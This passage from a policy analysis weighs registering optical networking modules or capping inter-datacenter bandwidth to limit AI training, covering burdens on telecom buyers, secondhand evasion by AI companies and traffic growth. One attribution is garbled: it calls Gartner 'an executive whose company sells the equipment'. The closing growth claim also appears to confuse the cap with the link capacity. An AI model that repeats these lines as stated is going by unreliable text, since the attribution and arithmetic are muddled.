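An inventory can show how much data a site could send, but not what the data is for. Telecom operators use the same family of coherent pluggable modules in networks that carry home broadband, mobile calls and business traffic. Cignal AI estimates that cloud and colocation companies spent about $1.7 billion on these modules in 2025, telecom operators $293 million, and enterprises and governments $62 million. A register of every module would therefore burden many buyers who have nothing to do with AI training.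 A cap that applied only at AI datacenters would spare most of them, but leave a large supply of unregistered modules that an AI company could buy secondhand.

At the AI sites themselves, the conflict may be smaller than it appears. Gartner, an executive whose company sells the equipment, estimates that connecting AI workloads across datacenters takes about 15 times the capacity of traditional traffic between them. By that ratio, a link designed for 6 petabits per second of AI traffic would need about 0.4 petabits per second for everything else, which would fit under a limit of 1 petabit per second. The estimate is rough, and a site with many cloud customers could need much more capacity for non-AI traffic.

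As with a bandwidth cap, growing customer traffic would pressure the regulator to raise the limit. At 35 percent growth a year, that traffic would fill the whole link in about three years.
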